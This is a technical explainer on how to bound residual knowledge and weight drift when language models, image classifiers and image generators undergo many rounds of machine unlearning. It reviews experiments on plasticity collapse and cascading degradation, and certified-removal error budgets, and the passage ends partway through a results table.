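# Bounding what remains after repeated machine unlearning in deployed models

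## What repeated unlearning is and what has to be bounded

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model to remove a particular fact, text or skill. Retraining a large language model from scratch without the unwanted data is far too expensive to do for every request. Most research on unlearning has studied a single deletion from a fresh model, but a model in public use undergoes many deletions over months or years, each altering a model that earlier ones have already changed. Small remnants of the deleted material, and small changes inside the model, can then accumulate without anyone measuring the total.

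### Basic terms

A neural network computes its outputs from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the right one. For a language model, the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples, as in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026). To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

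A deletion request comes with a forget set, which contains the examples, facts or behaviours to remove. The developer also needs a retain set, which is data that represents what the model should still know and do afterwards. The natural standard of success is the retrained reference, the model that would result from training again without the deleted data. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned weights and the retrained weights follow the same probability distribution (training involves chance, so it does not give the same weights twice). The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough for exact unlearning.

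Hardly anyone can compute this reference for a large language model, because doing so requires the expensive retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Experimenters instead build a small substitute. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) generate two separate collections of invented material, one to forget and one to retain. They fine-tune one copy of a model (train it a little further) on both collections and another copy on the retain collection alone. The first copy then goes through unlearning, and the second serves as the reference. This works because the invented facts can only have come from the fine-tuning. There is no such substitute for a fact that the model learned in its original training from documents nobody has listed.

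### The usual updates

Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the update has no natural stopping point, and developers usually add a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler. It penalises the probability that the model gives to the forget answers, relative to the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives them. Training towards refusals teaches the model to reply to the forget questions with some version of "I don't know".

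All three can look reasonable after one deletion. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) ran them for five rounds on TOFU, a test built from questions about 200 invented authors. The starting model had one billion weights and had learned all the authors. Each round removed two authors, or 40 question-answer pairs. Utility here is a combined score between 0 and 1 for performance on everything the model should keep. Overlap is the wording that the model's replies share with the correct answers to the deleted questions, across all sets deleted so far.

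| Update | Utility after round 1 | Utility after round 5 | Overlap after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 | 0.17 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.496 | 0.32 |
| Refusals | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.02 |

Refusal training has the lowest overlap, but by then the model can answer almost nothing, so the figure reflects a broken model more than a successful deletion. These results come from a single run on a small model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the difference between the first and second columns is large.

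The same experiment also shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. After the first round, refusal training had cut the overlap from 0.92 to 0.08 with little loss of utility. But exact memorization had fallen only from 0.98 to 0.67. This is the fraction of words in the original answer that the model predicts correctly when given the words before them. The model had stopped giving the answers but still retained a good part of them.

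### Where requests come from, and why they come in rounds

Privacy law is the steadiest source of unlearning requests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the joint body of the authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which draws on answers from 764 organisations, lists erasure among the data rights people use most.

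How far the right applies to a trained model is less settled. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping* (2026), a draft for consultation, acknowledge that once training is over "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". In particular, if a developer has unintentionally scraped sensitive data, such as health data, the guidelines say the developer should constantly monitor the system's outputs and immediately block any such data that appears, for example with a stronger output filter. They add that, in the longer term, unlearning could replace filters or retraining if algorithms can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data". None of the three updates above offers any guarantee. Certificates, which are proved limits on how far an unlearned model can differ from a reference model, come closer.

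Copyright is a second source. The survey by Xu and colleagues notes that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles. A rights holder may want its whole catalogue removed from a model at once. The third source is the developer's concern about hazardous knowledge. The forget set is then a subject, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, and the usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

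Requests of all these kinds can arrive at any time in a model's life. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, regard updating the model for each request as impractical and assume that developers will collect requests and process them in batches. Each batch ends in a new release and counts as one round. The French data protection authority, CNIL, likewise permits periodic retraining that covers several requests together in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). According to CNIL, a developer must normally respond within one month, or within three if requests are complex or numerous, and can use filters until the next training run if it comes later. Twenty rounds would take less than two years with monthly releases, or five years with a release every three months.

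In symbols, let θ₀ be the weights of the original model, Fₜ the forget set of round t, and U the unlearning method. Then

θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁, Fₜ).

In round t, the method starts from the last released model and works on the newest forget set, Fₜ, but the retrained reference is a model trained without any of the sets F₁ to Fₜ. The earlier sets may no longer exist, because people who ask for their personal data to be erased will not want the developer to keep a copy for later rounds. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) includes this constraint in its problem definition for image generators. The developer discards each deleted item after its round, and the final model must still resemble one trained without any of the deleted items.

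Users can query every release of a model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes deletion as an exchange over many rounds, in which people may inspect the model before deciding what to request. In one example, Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to request anything. A few weeks and several updates later, the model outputs her personal details, and she asks for their removal. Her request depends on how earlier deletions changed the model. Some proofs of unlearning do not cover this case because they assume that the sequence of requests was fixed before the first release. Unlearning must also work in every round, not only the last, because if round 7 leaks something, users of that release can read it even if round 8 fixes the leak.

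### Residual competence and its ceiling

Residual competence is how well the model can still do what a deletion should have removed, measured on the forget set itself or on related prompts. Over a series of rounds, C(i, t) is the score on forget set i after round t. This score exists only once set i has had its own round, so round 1 produces one score, round 2 produces two, and twenty rounds produce 210 in total.

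The first score for each set measures how well the deletion initially worked, and later scores measure whether it lasted. Shi and colleagues found that in image classifiers, later deletions worked less and less well, and the model regained what it had learned from earlier sets without being trained on them again. Further training on other data can also bring back deleted material.

Filling in the triangle is difficult because someone has to keep test questions for every past forget set. This isn't much of a problem for hazardous knowledge, since the questions exist anyway. It is awkward for personal data, because a list of questions and answers about Alice is itself a file on Alice. Research papers mostly avoid this problem. Belieni and colleagues, for instance, deny the unlearning method access to earlier forget sets but use all of them for the evaluation. A developer with a duty to erase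 may not be able to keep those sets.

A ceiling is the highest residual competence that the developer decides in advance to accept. The survey by Xu and colleagues defines a successful removal using similar limits. Residual influence must stay below a maximum, utility above a minimum, and change in unrelated behaviour below another maximum. The developer declares all three limits before judging the result, and they must hold under every kind of access or attack tested and at every time of observation. If a required test is missing, the claim of removal is unsupported.

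An absolute ceiling is a fixed maximum score. It suits hazardous knowledge, where the worry is what a user could do with the model and the source of the knowledge matters little. On questions with four options, blind guessing gets 25% right, so the ceiling should be slightly higher, for example 30%. A score far below 25% would be no improvement, because a model must still be able to recognise the right answer to avoid it that reliably.

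A relative ceiling is the score of the retrained reference, perhaps with a small margin. It suits privacy and copyright, where the complaint is that the model learned from particular data. A model that never saw a novelist's biography may still guess from her name which language she writes in, and nobody has a claim against that guess. Requiring a score of zero would force the model to lose general knowledge it acquired properly. For hazardous knowledge, a relative ceiling can be too loose. A model retrained without one collection of papers on a pathogen might still do well on the questions because of what it learned from textbooks. Relative ceilings are also expensive to maintain, because the reference changes with every round.

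### Why a limit per round does not limit the total

Suppose a developer compares each new release with the one before it and requires that the score on every earlier forget set rise by no more than one point. Suppose also that each deletion initially lowers the score on its own forget set to 26% on four-option questions. The table shows the worst case this rule allows.

| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 20 |
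|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 45 |
| Set 2 | – | 26 | 27 | 44 |
| Set 3 | – | – | 26 | 43 |
| Set 20 | – | – | – | 26 |

Every round passes the check, but the first set can lose 19 points of forgetting over the 19 rounds that follow it. A ceiling of 30% would have stopped the process at round 6, when the first set reached 31%. An average over all past sets would have crossed that ceiling later, and it understates the damage because after round 20 it is 35.5%, 9.5 points below the figure for the worst set.

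One remedy is to measure against a fixed point, as Belieni and colleagues do. They require the unlearning loss on every earlier forget set to stay within a tolerance of its value at the end of that set's own round. The tolerance applies in both directions because pushing an old deletion further can reduce utility. Under such a rule, with a tolerance of one point, the first set could never pass 27%. The weakness is that the fixed point depends on how well the original deletion worked. If a poor deletion only got its set down to 60%, the rule would keep it near 60%, so the rule also needs a separate ceiling.

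Another remedy is to fix the total and divide it among the rounds. A total of four points over 20 rounds allows 0.2 points per round. If the number of rounds is unknown, the allowances can shrink (two points, then one, then half a point, and so on) so that their sum never exceeds four. Such small allowances are probably impossible to check. On a forget set of 40 questions, one answer is worth 2.5 points, so even the original one-point tolerance is smaller than the test can measure. With 1,000 four-option questions, the score from pure guessing still varies by about 1.4 points either way. This favors large test sets and ceilings that leave some room above chance.

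### Drift

The second quantity to bound is drift, the change in the weights. For one round, drift is the length of the step from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Total drift is the sum of these lengths over all rounds. As with the scores, the limits add up, so if each round may move the weights by at most one unit, total drift over 20 rounds can reach 20 units. The distance between the current model and the original can be much smaller, since later steps may undo earlier ones. Even 20 one-unit steps at right angles to each other end only about 4.5 units from the start. A developer who sets a limit has to specify whether it applies to total drift or to distance from the original model.

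Drift has a major practical advantage over residual competence, because the developer can measure it without forget data, using two sets of weights they already have. The two quantities are also related. If the loss on set i changes by at most G for each unit that the weights move, then a total drift of D since round i can have changed that loss by at most G × D. This may be a useful guarantee for a small and well-understood model. For a large network, nobody knows a value of G that is both safe and small enough to be informative, so we can infer little about any particular forget set from a limit on drift. Developers also still need to check output drift, the change in what the model produces, because a small weight change in the wrong direction can alter outputs a great deal.

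It is also unclear how much drift the limit should allow. Xu and colleagues argue in *FIT to Forget* that too much drift makes the model collapse, while with too little, a small amount of further training or merely storing the weights at lower precision may bring the deleted material back. On that view, the limit has to allow enough drift for each deletion to be effective.

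## Image classifiers that forget less with each round

Drift limits guard against deletions that change a model too much. Shi and colleagues studied image classifiers whose weights moved less with each round even without such a limit, and whose deletions became less effective. They use the term "plasticity collapse" for this progressive loss of the ability to forget in a model that otherwise keeps its accuracy. Its two forms are forward failure, in which each new deletion works less well than the one before, and backward failure, in which the model again recognises an earlier forget set without having been shown that data since.

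### The experiment

The experiments used two collections of small photographs, each with its own network: Tiny-ImageNet with VGG-16-BN, and CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-110. Each round removed either a random 1% of the training images or one whole class, such as all the images of one animal. Shi and colleagues tested five methods:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on the retain set alone.
- NegGrad+ adds gradient ascent on the forget set.
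- Random labelling trains the model to give randomly chosen labels to the forget set.
- SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- MUNBa treats forgetting and retaining as two parties to a bargain and computes a compromise step.

The main measure was forget accuracy, the share of the forget set that the model still classified correctly after the round. For comparison, each method also deleted single sets from the original model.

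With random sets on Tiny-ImageNet, forget accuracy rose over the rounds for all five methods. On average, accuracy on the last set was about 33.2% higher than after a single deletion, and NegGrad+ did worst. Whole classes are easier to remove, and most methods brought forget accuracy close to 0% in a single deletion. But over many rounds it clearly rose for fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and MUNBa. Random labelling and SalUn still removed new classes fairly well, but previously deleted classes became recognisable again. With SalUn, this happened to most of the classes deleted in roughly rounds 35 to 60. This last result comes from a single run, while the accuracy curves average three.

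The results on CIFAR-100 were more mixed.

| Method | Random 1% sets | Whole classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Lost utility | Ineffective even once |
| NegGrad+ | Lost utility | Forward failure |
| Random labelling | Forward failure | Backward failure |
| SalUn | Forward failure | Backward failure |
| MUNBa | Ineffective even once | Ineffective even once |

Shi and colleagues describe plasticity collapse as universal, but only five of these ten combinations show it. The other five damaged the model or never worked, and the definition of collapse excludes them.

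For random sets, 0% is also the wrong target, because a model retrained without the deleted images would still recognise them about as well as new ones. The comparison here is with a single deletion, not retraining, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise exceeds what would remain after a perfect deletion.

Park, Shin and Woo (2026) did include a retrained reference in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, and they found both failures within three rounds. They used SalUn to remove three CIFAR-100 classes per round. Accuracy on the newest forget set was about 1% each time, but accuracy on the earlier sets was 16.1% after round 2 and 16.8% after round 3, against 0% for the reference. In another test, they removed 20 people per round from a model that estimated age group from photographs. The reference classified about 72% of the deleted photographs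 correctly. After unlearning with SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, the model classified 76.5% correctly in the first round, 99.6% in the second and 100% in the third, when it was as accurate on the people just removed as on those it was supposed to remember.

### The argument from exponential growth

Shi and colleagues explain the collapse with a linear model, whose outputs are the inputs X multiplied by the weights θ. The loss on a forget set with n examples and labels y is |Xθ − y|²/2n, and its gradient is Xᵀ(Xθ − y)/n. One step of gradient ascent with step size η gives

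θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (η/n)Xₜᵀ(Xₜθₜ₋₁ − yₜ) = (I + Mₜ)θₜ₋₁ − bₜ,

where Mₜ = (η/n)XₜᵀXₜ and bₜ = (η/n)Xₜᵀyₜ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Over many rounds, the old weights go through the product of all the matrices I + Mₜ.

The theorem assumes that the forget sets share a group of directions W in the space of weights. Each Mₜ has to map W into itself, and vᵀMₜv has to be at least ρ|v|² for every v in W, where ρ is a positive number. Then

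|(I + Mₜ)v|² = |v|² + 2vᵀMₜv + |Mₜv|² ≥ (1 + 2ρ + ρ²)|v|² = (1 + ρ)²|v|².

The last term is at least ρ²|v|² because vᵀMₜv cannot exceed |v| times |Mₜv|. (The published proof leaves this term out, and the inequality fails without it, but the result is correct.) Each round therefore stretches v by a factor of at least 1 + ρ, and n rounds stretch it by at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ. If ρ is 0.05, 60 rounds stretch v by a factor of at least about 18.7.

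Training on a retain set at the same time counteracts this growth. If the retain loss has weight λ, the matrix becomes I + Mᶠ − λMʳ, where Mᶠ comes from the forget set and Mʳ from the retain set. The growth continues only if Mᶠ outweighs λMʳ on W. When the forget set is a random sample of the same data, the two matrices should be nearly equal along widely shared directions, so little growth remains when λ is close to 1. A further theorem extends the result to neural networks that stay close enough to their starting weights to behave like linear models.

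The step from growth to failure is informal. Shi and colleagues point out that the weights did not in fact explode, so something must have counteracted the growth. Either later steps avoided W, which would weaken new deletions, or they pushed back along W, which would undo old ones. However, the recursion contains the whole algorithm, and nothing in it makes either of these happen. Take a model with one weight, and suppose that the same value θ* fits every forget set best. Then

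θₜ − θ* = (1 + ρ)(θₜ₋₁ − θ*).

An initial error of 0.1 becomes 1.87 after 60 rounds. The steps get longer, and the model gets worse on every forget set. This is the opposite of forward failure, where the steps shrink and the model still recognises what it should forget.

Three of the five methods also don't fit the growing recursion. Fine-tuning has no forget term. Random labelling and SalUn lower a loss on new labels. In the linear model this gives the matrix I − M, which shrinks vectors or leaves them unchanged at ordinary step sizes. Yet all three methods show plasticity collapse. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what causes the failures, although the experiments are good evidence that they occur.

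### A simpler explanation

*AMUN* (2025) gives a more ordinary explanation for forward failure. It removed 2% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, in each of five rounds. A deletion succeeded if an attacker could not tell from the model's behaviour that the deleted images had been in the training data. The deletions became less effective with each round. When the method had access to retain data, that data included the round 5 images in rounds 1 to 4, so the model had trained on them four more times and become more confident in its predictions on them.

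This would also explain the results with fine-tuning, which only trains on retained data. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the retain set can include anything outside the current forget set, so it may well have included future forget sets. One could test this explanation by training a model on the retain data for as many steps as in the full series, without deleting anything, and then deleting one set. If that deletion is just as weak, the cause is the extra training, not the accumulated deletions.

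Extra training on retained data cannot be the only cause. In *AMUN*, unlearning also became less effective when no retained data was used, apparently because the model itself was deteriorating. The paper recommends processing deletion requests in batches or using at least a sample of the retained data. Extra training also doesn't explain backward failure, since the returning sets are no longer supposed to be in the training data.

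### Two monitors

Shi and colleagues propose two numbers that a developer could track without any forget data. Both compare the latest weight change, uₜ, with the main direction in which the weights have moved over the series. The energy ratio is the share of the squared length of uₜ that lies along this direction. If a step has length 2 and 1.8 of it lies along the main direction, the ratio is (1.8/2)² = 0.81. For a later step of length 1 with 0.1 along that direction, the ratio is 0.01. The projection coefficient is the signed length of uₜ along the main direction, which is 1.8 and 0.1 in these examples and is negative if the step goes backwards. Either number can also use several main directions.

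In forward failure, an operator would see the energy ratio fall towards zero while forget accuracy rises. In backward failure, the projection coefficient was close to zero in the rounds whose forget sets later returned, and it swung between large positive and negative values in the surrounding rounds. Shi and colleagues interpret the swings as deletions undoing one another. The weight changes that removed the returning sets were also unusually small, which may be a simpler explanation for their return, since a small change is probably easier to reverse.

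The numbers would be most useful for detecting backward failure. A developer can test for forward failure directly, because the current forget set is still available. Once the developer has discarded the old sets, a coefficient near zero could be a warning that a deletion may not last.

Neither number has yet worked as an online monitor, though. Shi and colleagues computed the main direction from all the updates of the finished run, but a developer in round 10 doesn't have the later updates. Using the whole run also causes some of the decline, because the direction that best fits it mostly follows the largest updates, which in forward failure come early. Small late updates that point elsewhere then score close to zero whether or not they remove anything. A developer could instead fix the direction after the first ten rounds, or recompute it each round from past updates. Either would give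 different numbers, and someone would have to find out what value should trigger an alarm and how often the alarm would be false.

A low energy ratio also doesn't prove that a deletion was weak. That would follow only if everything the forget set depends on were within W. The theorem assumes only that each M maps W into itself, so a step outside W might still remove the data.

### Image generators that break instead

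Image generators fail in almost the opposite way. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed twelve artistic styles or twelve kinds of object, one after another, from a model that draws pictures from written prompts. One method they used, Concept Ablation, trains the model to draw a harmless replacement whenever a prompt asks for the deleted concept. They used separate classifiers to identify what the pictures showed. The deleted concepts stayed deleted, but the model quickly lost the ability to draw other things, and after twelve removals it produced no meaningful pictures.

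When Lee and colleagues deleted concepts one at a time, the distance from the original weights grew sharply. It stayed almost constant when they returned to the original model for each new request and removed all the requested concepts together. More training steps could have explained the difference, so they ran a control that stopped each deletion at 99% success. After six concepts, both procedures had used 2,100 steps in total, yet the one-by-one model had moved much further. Removing all the concepts together preserves the model better, but the developer has to repeat every earlier deletion with each new request.

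Lee and colleagues estimate how drift from the original weights changes the loss on retained concepts. At distance d, the change is at most about g·d + ½h·d², where g is the size of the gradient at the original weights and h measures how strongly the loss curves there. They found that h is tiny near the original model, so small drift should do little harm. But h grew with distance, and the formula omits higher-order terms, so it is least reliable at the distances where the models collapsed.

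The replacement concept may explain why the drift adds up. Lee and colleagues found that deleting different concepts changes the weights in very similar ways if the replacement is the same, and changes in the same direction add up without cancelling.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, reached a similar diagnosis over 100 deletions. In their analysis, each deletion i has a vector βᵢ that determines how strongly a prompt c triggers it, and a vector αᵢ that gives the direction in which it shifts the output. The squared total shift is the sum over all pairs i and j of

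(βᵢ·c)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·c).

With 100 deletions, 100 of these terms involve a single deletion and 9,900 involve two different ones. If the output directions overlap, the 9,900 can dominate, and they affect prompts unrelated to any deleted concept.

A recognition program could identify 70.6% of the celebrities meant to be kept in the original model's images. After 100 other celebrities had been deleted, that figure fell to 0% with the gradient projection that Lee and colleagues had found helpful over twelve deletions. Wu and colleagues kept it at 65.9% by protecting the shared replacement and steering each new change away from earlier ones. The program still identified 3.5% of the deleted celebrities in their model's images. It identified none in the images from the gradient projection model, which had collapsed and produced almost nothing but noise.

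### Deletions that make the next one harsher

In language models, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, found that earlier deletions can weaken the model's knowledge of material that nobody has asked to remove yet. They deleted four of the fictional TOFU authors in each of five rounds, using NPO and a retain loss. Before an author was due to be deleted, the model already gave much lower probabilities to the correct answers. Applying the full deletion to this partly forgotten material then did unnecessary damage, which they call cascading degradation. In one model, the first deletion reduced utility by 0.04 and the fifth by 0.12, even though they halved the learning rate after every round.

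They also prove a version of this for gradient ascent on a logistic model, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. If the model gives probability π to the correct label of an example, the size of the weight update from that example is proportional to 1 − π. That factor is 0.05 at 95% confidence, but 0.40, eight times as much, if an earlier deletion has reduced the confidence to 60%.

The proposition covers two forget sets in which each example has a closely related counterpart with the same label. After T steps on the second set, the model has changed more than it would have without the first deletion, by at least T·C·√n, where C is a positive constant and n is the number of examples. The proof weights the change by the data, so the bound applies only to how far the scores on the second forget set move, not to the distance between the weights. The proof also assumes a fixed number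 of steps. A developer who stops as soon as the forget score is low enough would probably need fewer steps on half-forgotten data, and the extra change could then disappear.

As the theory suggests, unrelated requests did less harm. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between deleting news articles and Harry Potter books, switching to the other collection reduced utility less than deleting a second book in a row.

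The paper's own method, ALKN, adapts to what the model has already forgotten. It trains a copy of the model to fit the forget set more closely, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. The training targets are softer where the model's confidence is already low, and different rounds mostly change different weights. After five rounds, ALKN's utility had fallen from 0.52 to 0.45, compared with 0.18 for NPO with a retain loss. Overlap with the deleted answers was about the same for both methods.

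### What may reconcile the results

For gradient ascent, the factor 1 − π could produce both patterns. If training on retained data makes the model more confident on a future forget set, π approaches 1, the steps almost vanish and the deletion is weak. If earlier deletions have made the model less confident, the steps are larger and do more damage. Wuerkaixi and colleagues kept the data of other rounds out of training, so their model never trained on future forget sets. This explanation doesn't work for random labelling or SalUn, which take their largest steps when the model is confident, so it remains unclear why their steps shrink.

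Selection probably also contributes. The definition of plasticity collapse excludes models that lose their utility, so it covers only models that stayed useful but failed to forget. On CIFAR-100, this exclusion removed two of the five methods from the analysis of random sets. The studies of generators and language models focus instead on lost utility, often in runs where the forgetting worked.

The measurements of drift are also compatible, because Shi and colleagues measured the length of each step, while Lee and colleagues measured the distance from the original model. For example, if steps of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on all point the same way, the model eventually moves almost 10 units from its start, even though the steps shrink every round.

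A developer who limits only drift per round would miss forward failure, because drift shrinks just as the deletions stop working. A ceiling on residual competence would catch that failure, but without a minimum for utility, a generator that draws only noise would pass.

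## Certified removal with an error budget that runs out

The experiments so far measured residual competence and lost utility after the damage had happened. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a method that computes an upper bound on the error of each deletion, adds up the bounds, and retrains the model when the sum passes a limit the developer chose before training. It was probably the first unlearning method with an explicit running budget. The method works for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models.

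### How the budget works

Guo and colleagues train on n examples by finding the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)|w|² + b·w.

The first term is the loss on the training data, and the second keeps the weights small. The third contains a random vector b, which the developer draws before training from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. This noise makes the trained weights slightly random, and that randomness later hides the errors that deletions introduce.

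At the trained weights, the gradient of L is zero. Once an example is gone, the gradient is no longer zero, because that example's contribution, Δ, is missing. The method corrects this with a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where the gradient will be zero again:

w′ = w + H⁻¹Δ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. If H were the same everywhere, the step would end exactly at the optimum for the remaining data. In logistic regression H changes a little along the way, so a small gradient r remains. If every input has length at most 1, then

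|r| ≤ γ(n − 1)|H⁻¹Δ|² ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)),

where γ limits how fast the curvature can change and C limits the gradient from any one example. The second inequality leaves out the small effect of b on Δ. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is about 0.1, so with λ = 0.01 and 400,000 remaining examples the bound is 0.01. It is very sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.0001 it would be 100, which is useless, so Guo and colleagues also give a tighter bound that the developer computes from the actual step and the actual data.

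The noise hides r because w′ is the exact optimum for a slightly different noise vector, b − r. Someone who sees only w′ would have to tell whether the developer drew b or b − r, and the two are almost equally likely if r is short compared with σ.

The next deletion starts from weights that already have a leftover gradient r₁. The Newton step corrects only for the newly deleted example, so the leftover becomes r₁ + r₂, whose length is at most |r₁| + |r₂|. The developer therefore keeps a running sum of the bounds and retrains before it exceeds

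σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

The parameters ε and δ set how close the unlearned model must stay to the retrained reference. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39, and noise with σ = 8.77 gives a limit of 1 on the accumulated error. If each deletion adds 0.01 to that error, the limit allows 100 deletions. The 101st triggers retraining, which resets the accumulated error to zero.

The error budget is the fixed total from the first section, divided among the rounds. The allowances in that section were too small to check with test questions. With certified removal, they come from a calculation, so an allowance of 0.01 is no harder to check than an allowance of 1, and the developer doesn't have to keep earlier forget sets.

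Deleting examples in a batch uses up the budget faster than deleting them one at a time. If the developer deletes m examples in one step, Δ can be m times as long, and the bound grows with the square of that length. In the example above, ten separate deletions would use 0.1, but one batch of ten could use about 1, the whole budget. Separate deletions take more computation because each needs a new H.

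A developer could also get a larger budget by adding more noise, because the limit is proportional to σ. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2021), in *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models*, measured how this affects accuracy. They define the error between two accuracies a and b as |a − b|/(a + b), in percent. With Guo and colleagues' method, the error in test accuracy stayed low for most noise levels and rose only from about σ = 10. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, it reached about 19% at σ = 100, which is equivalent to a fall from 90% accuracy to 61%.

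The proof requires a loss with a single optimum, which neural networks do not have, so Guo and colleagues apply their method only to the last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed. The certificate covers the whole network only if the earlier layers never learned from the deleted data, or if their training strictly limited what they could learn from any one example.

### What the certificate means for competence

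Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained reference, both random because of the noise. An (ε, δ) certificate is a proof that for every set S of possible models,

P(U in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R in S) + δ and P(R in S) ≤ e^ε · P(U in S) + δ.

When ε = 0 and δ = 0, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) states the condition for the model's answer to a single input. A statement about competence requires the stronger version for whole models, because a test score depends on many answers at once.

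To get such a statement, let S be the set of models that score above the ceiling. Suppose retraining produces a model above the ceiling with probability 1%. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so the unlearned model exceeds the ceiling with probability at most 1.65% plus δ. Before adding δ, the bound is 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At about ε = 4.6 it reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

The same bound holds for any test, including one nobody has thought of yet, because S can be any set of models. This is a large advantage over a fixed list of prompts. But the bound applies to one release at a time. Over 20 releases, the probability that at least one exceeds the ceiling could be as high as 33% plus 20δ. The developer also has to know the 1%, and estimating it takes hundreds of retraining runs, which is feasible for logistic regression but not for a large language model.

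A more basic problem is that retraining may not remove a harmful skill, as with the pathogen papers and textbooks in the first section. If 99% of retrained models are above the ceiling, the certificate implies that the unlearned model is almost certainly above it too. At ε = 0.5, the probability that the unlearned model is at or below the ceiling is at most 1.65% plus δ. A certificate can therefore support a relative ceiling, but it supports an absolute one only with separate evidence that retraining would remove the skill.

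### Error that does not accumulate

Guo and colleagues' method leaves the errors of earlier deletions uncorrected until the model is retrained, whereas the method in *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) corrects them in every round. After each deletion, it runs ordinary gradient descent steps on the remaining data, starting from the last model, and adds noise before release.

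They study convex models, whose loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. If the loss also curves upwards enough in every direction, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the optimum by at most some q below 1. Deleting one example moves the optimum by at most a small distance s. If d is the distance to the optimum after a round of T steps, then

dᵢ ≤ q^T(dᵢ₋₁ + s).

If s = 1, the starting point is the optimum, and each round runs enough steps that q^T = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.1 after the first round, 0.11 after the second and 0.111 after the third, and it never reaches 0.112. A fixed amount of noise can hide an error of that size for any number of rounds, so the budget never runs out.

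In this version, the developer publishes the noisy weights but keeps the noiseless ones as a hidden state and starts the next round from them. The noiseless weights may still contain traces of deleted data that the noise would have masked, which is a problem for a developer with a duty to erase. Neel and colleagues therefore also analyse a stricter version in which the developer keeps only the noisy weights.

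Each round must then also undo the noise from the previous release. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, and the largest draw so far is likely to grow with the number of releases. Allowing for these rare large draws while giving the same guarantee in every round requires more gradient steps per round as requests accumulate. The number of steps grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of requests. That double logarithm rises only from about 1.5 at the 100th request to 2.6 at the millionth, which adds a few gradient steps.

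How fast a budget runs out can also depend on the proof. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise at every gradient step and computes each gradient from a small batch of data. Its bound on the difference from retraining grows linearly with the number of requests, because the proof tracks distances between weights, and distances add up. An earlier analysis of a similar method compared the probability distributions directly, using a measure called Rényi divergence. Each time such comparisons are chained, the bound gets looser, so that bound grew exponentially. A developer who relied on the earlier bound would have to retrain or take many more gradient steps after a few requests, even if the actual error were small.

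### Using test accuracy to decide when to retrain

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose a cheaper trigger for retraining. They want to limit disparity, which is the difference between the updated model and the retrained reference in accuracy on the deleted data. Measuring it directly would require the retrained reference, and perhaps also data that the developer has already discarded. They therefore estimate it from the change in ordinary test accuracy since the original training:

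estimated disparity = c × change in test accuracy.

Both quantities use the |a − b|/(a + b) measure, and this c is unrelated to the c in the noise formula. The developer finds c before deployment by unlearning a large part of the data as a trial and retraining once for comparison. If the trial gives a disparity of 6% and a test accuracy change of 3%, c is 2. With a disparity limit of 4%, the developer would retrain when the test accuracy change reaches 2%, for example when accuracy falls from 90% to about 86.5%.

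Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested the estimate on six datasets, using an unlearning method that also takes Newton steps but computes them from the remaining data. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points of disparity.

| Dataset | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | 0.96 | 0.4 |
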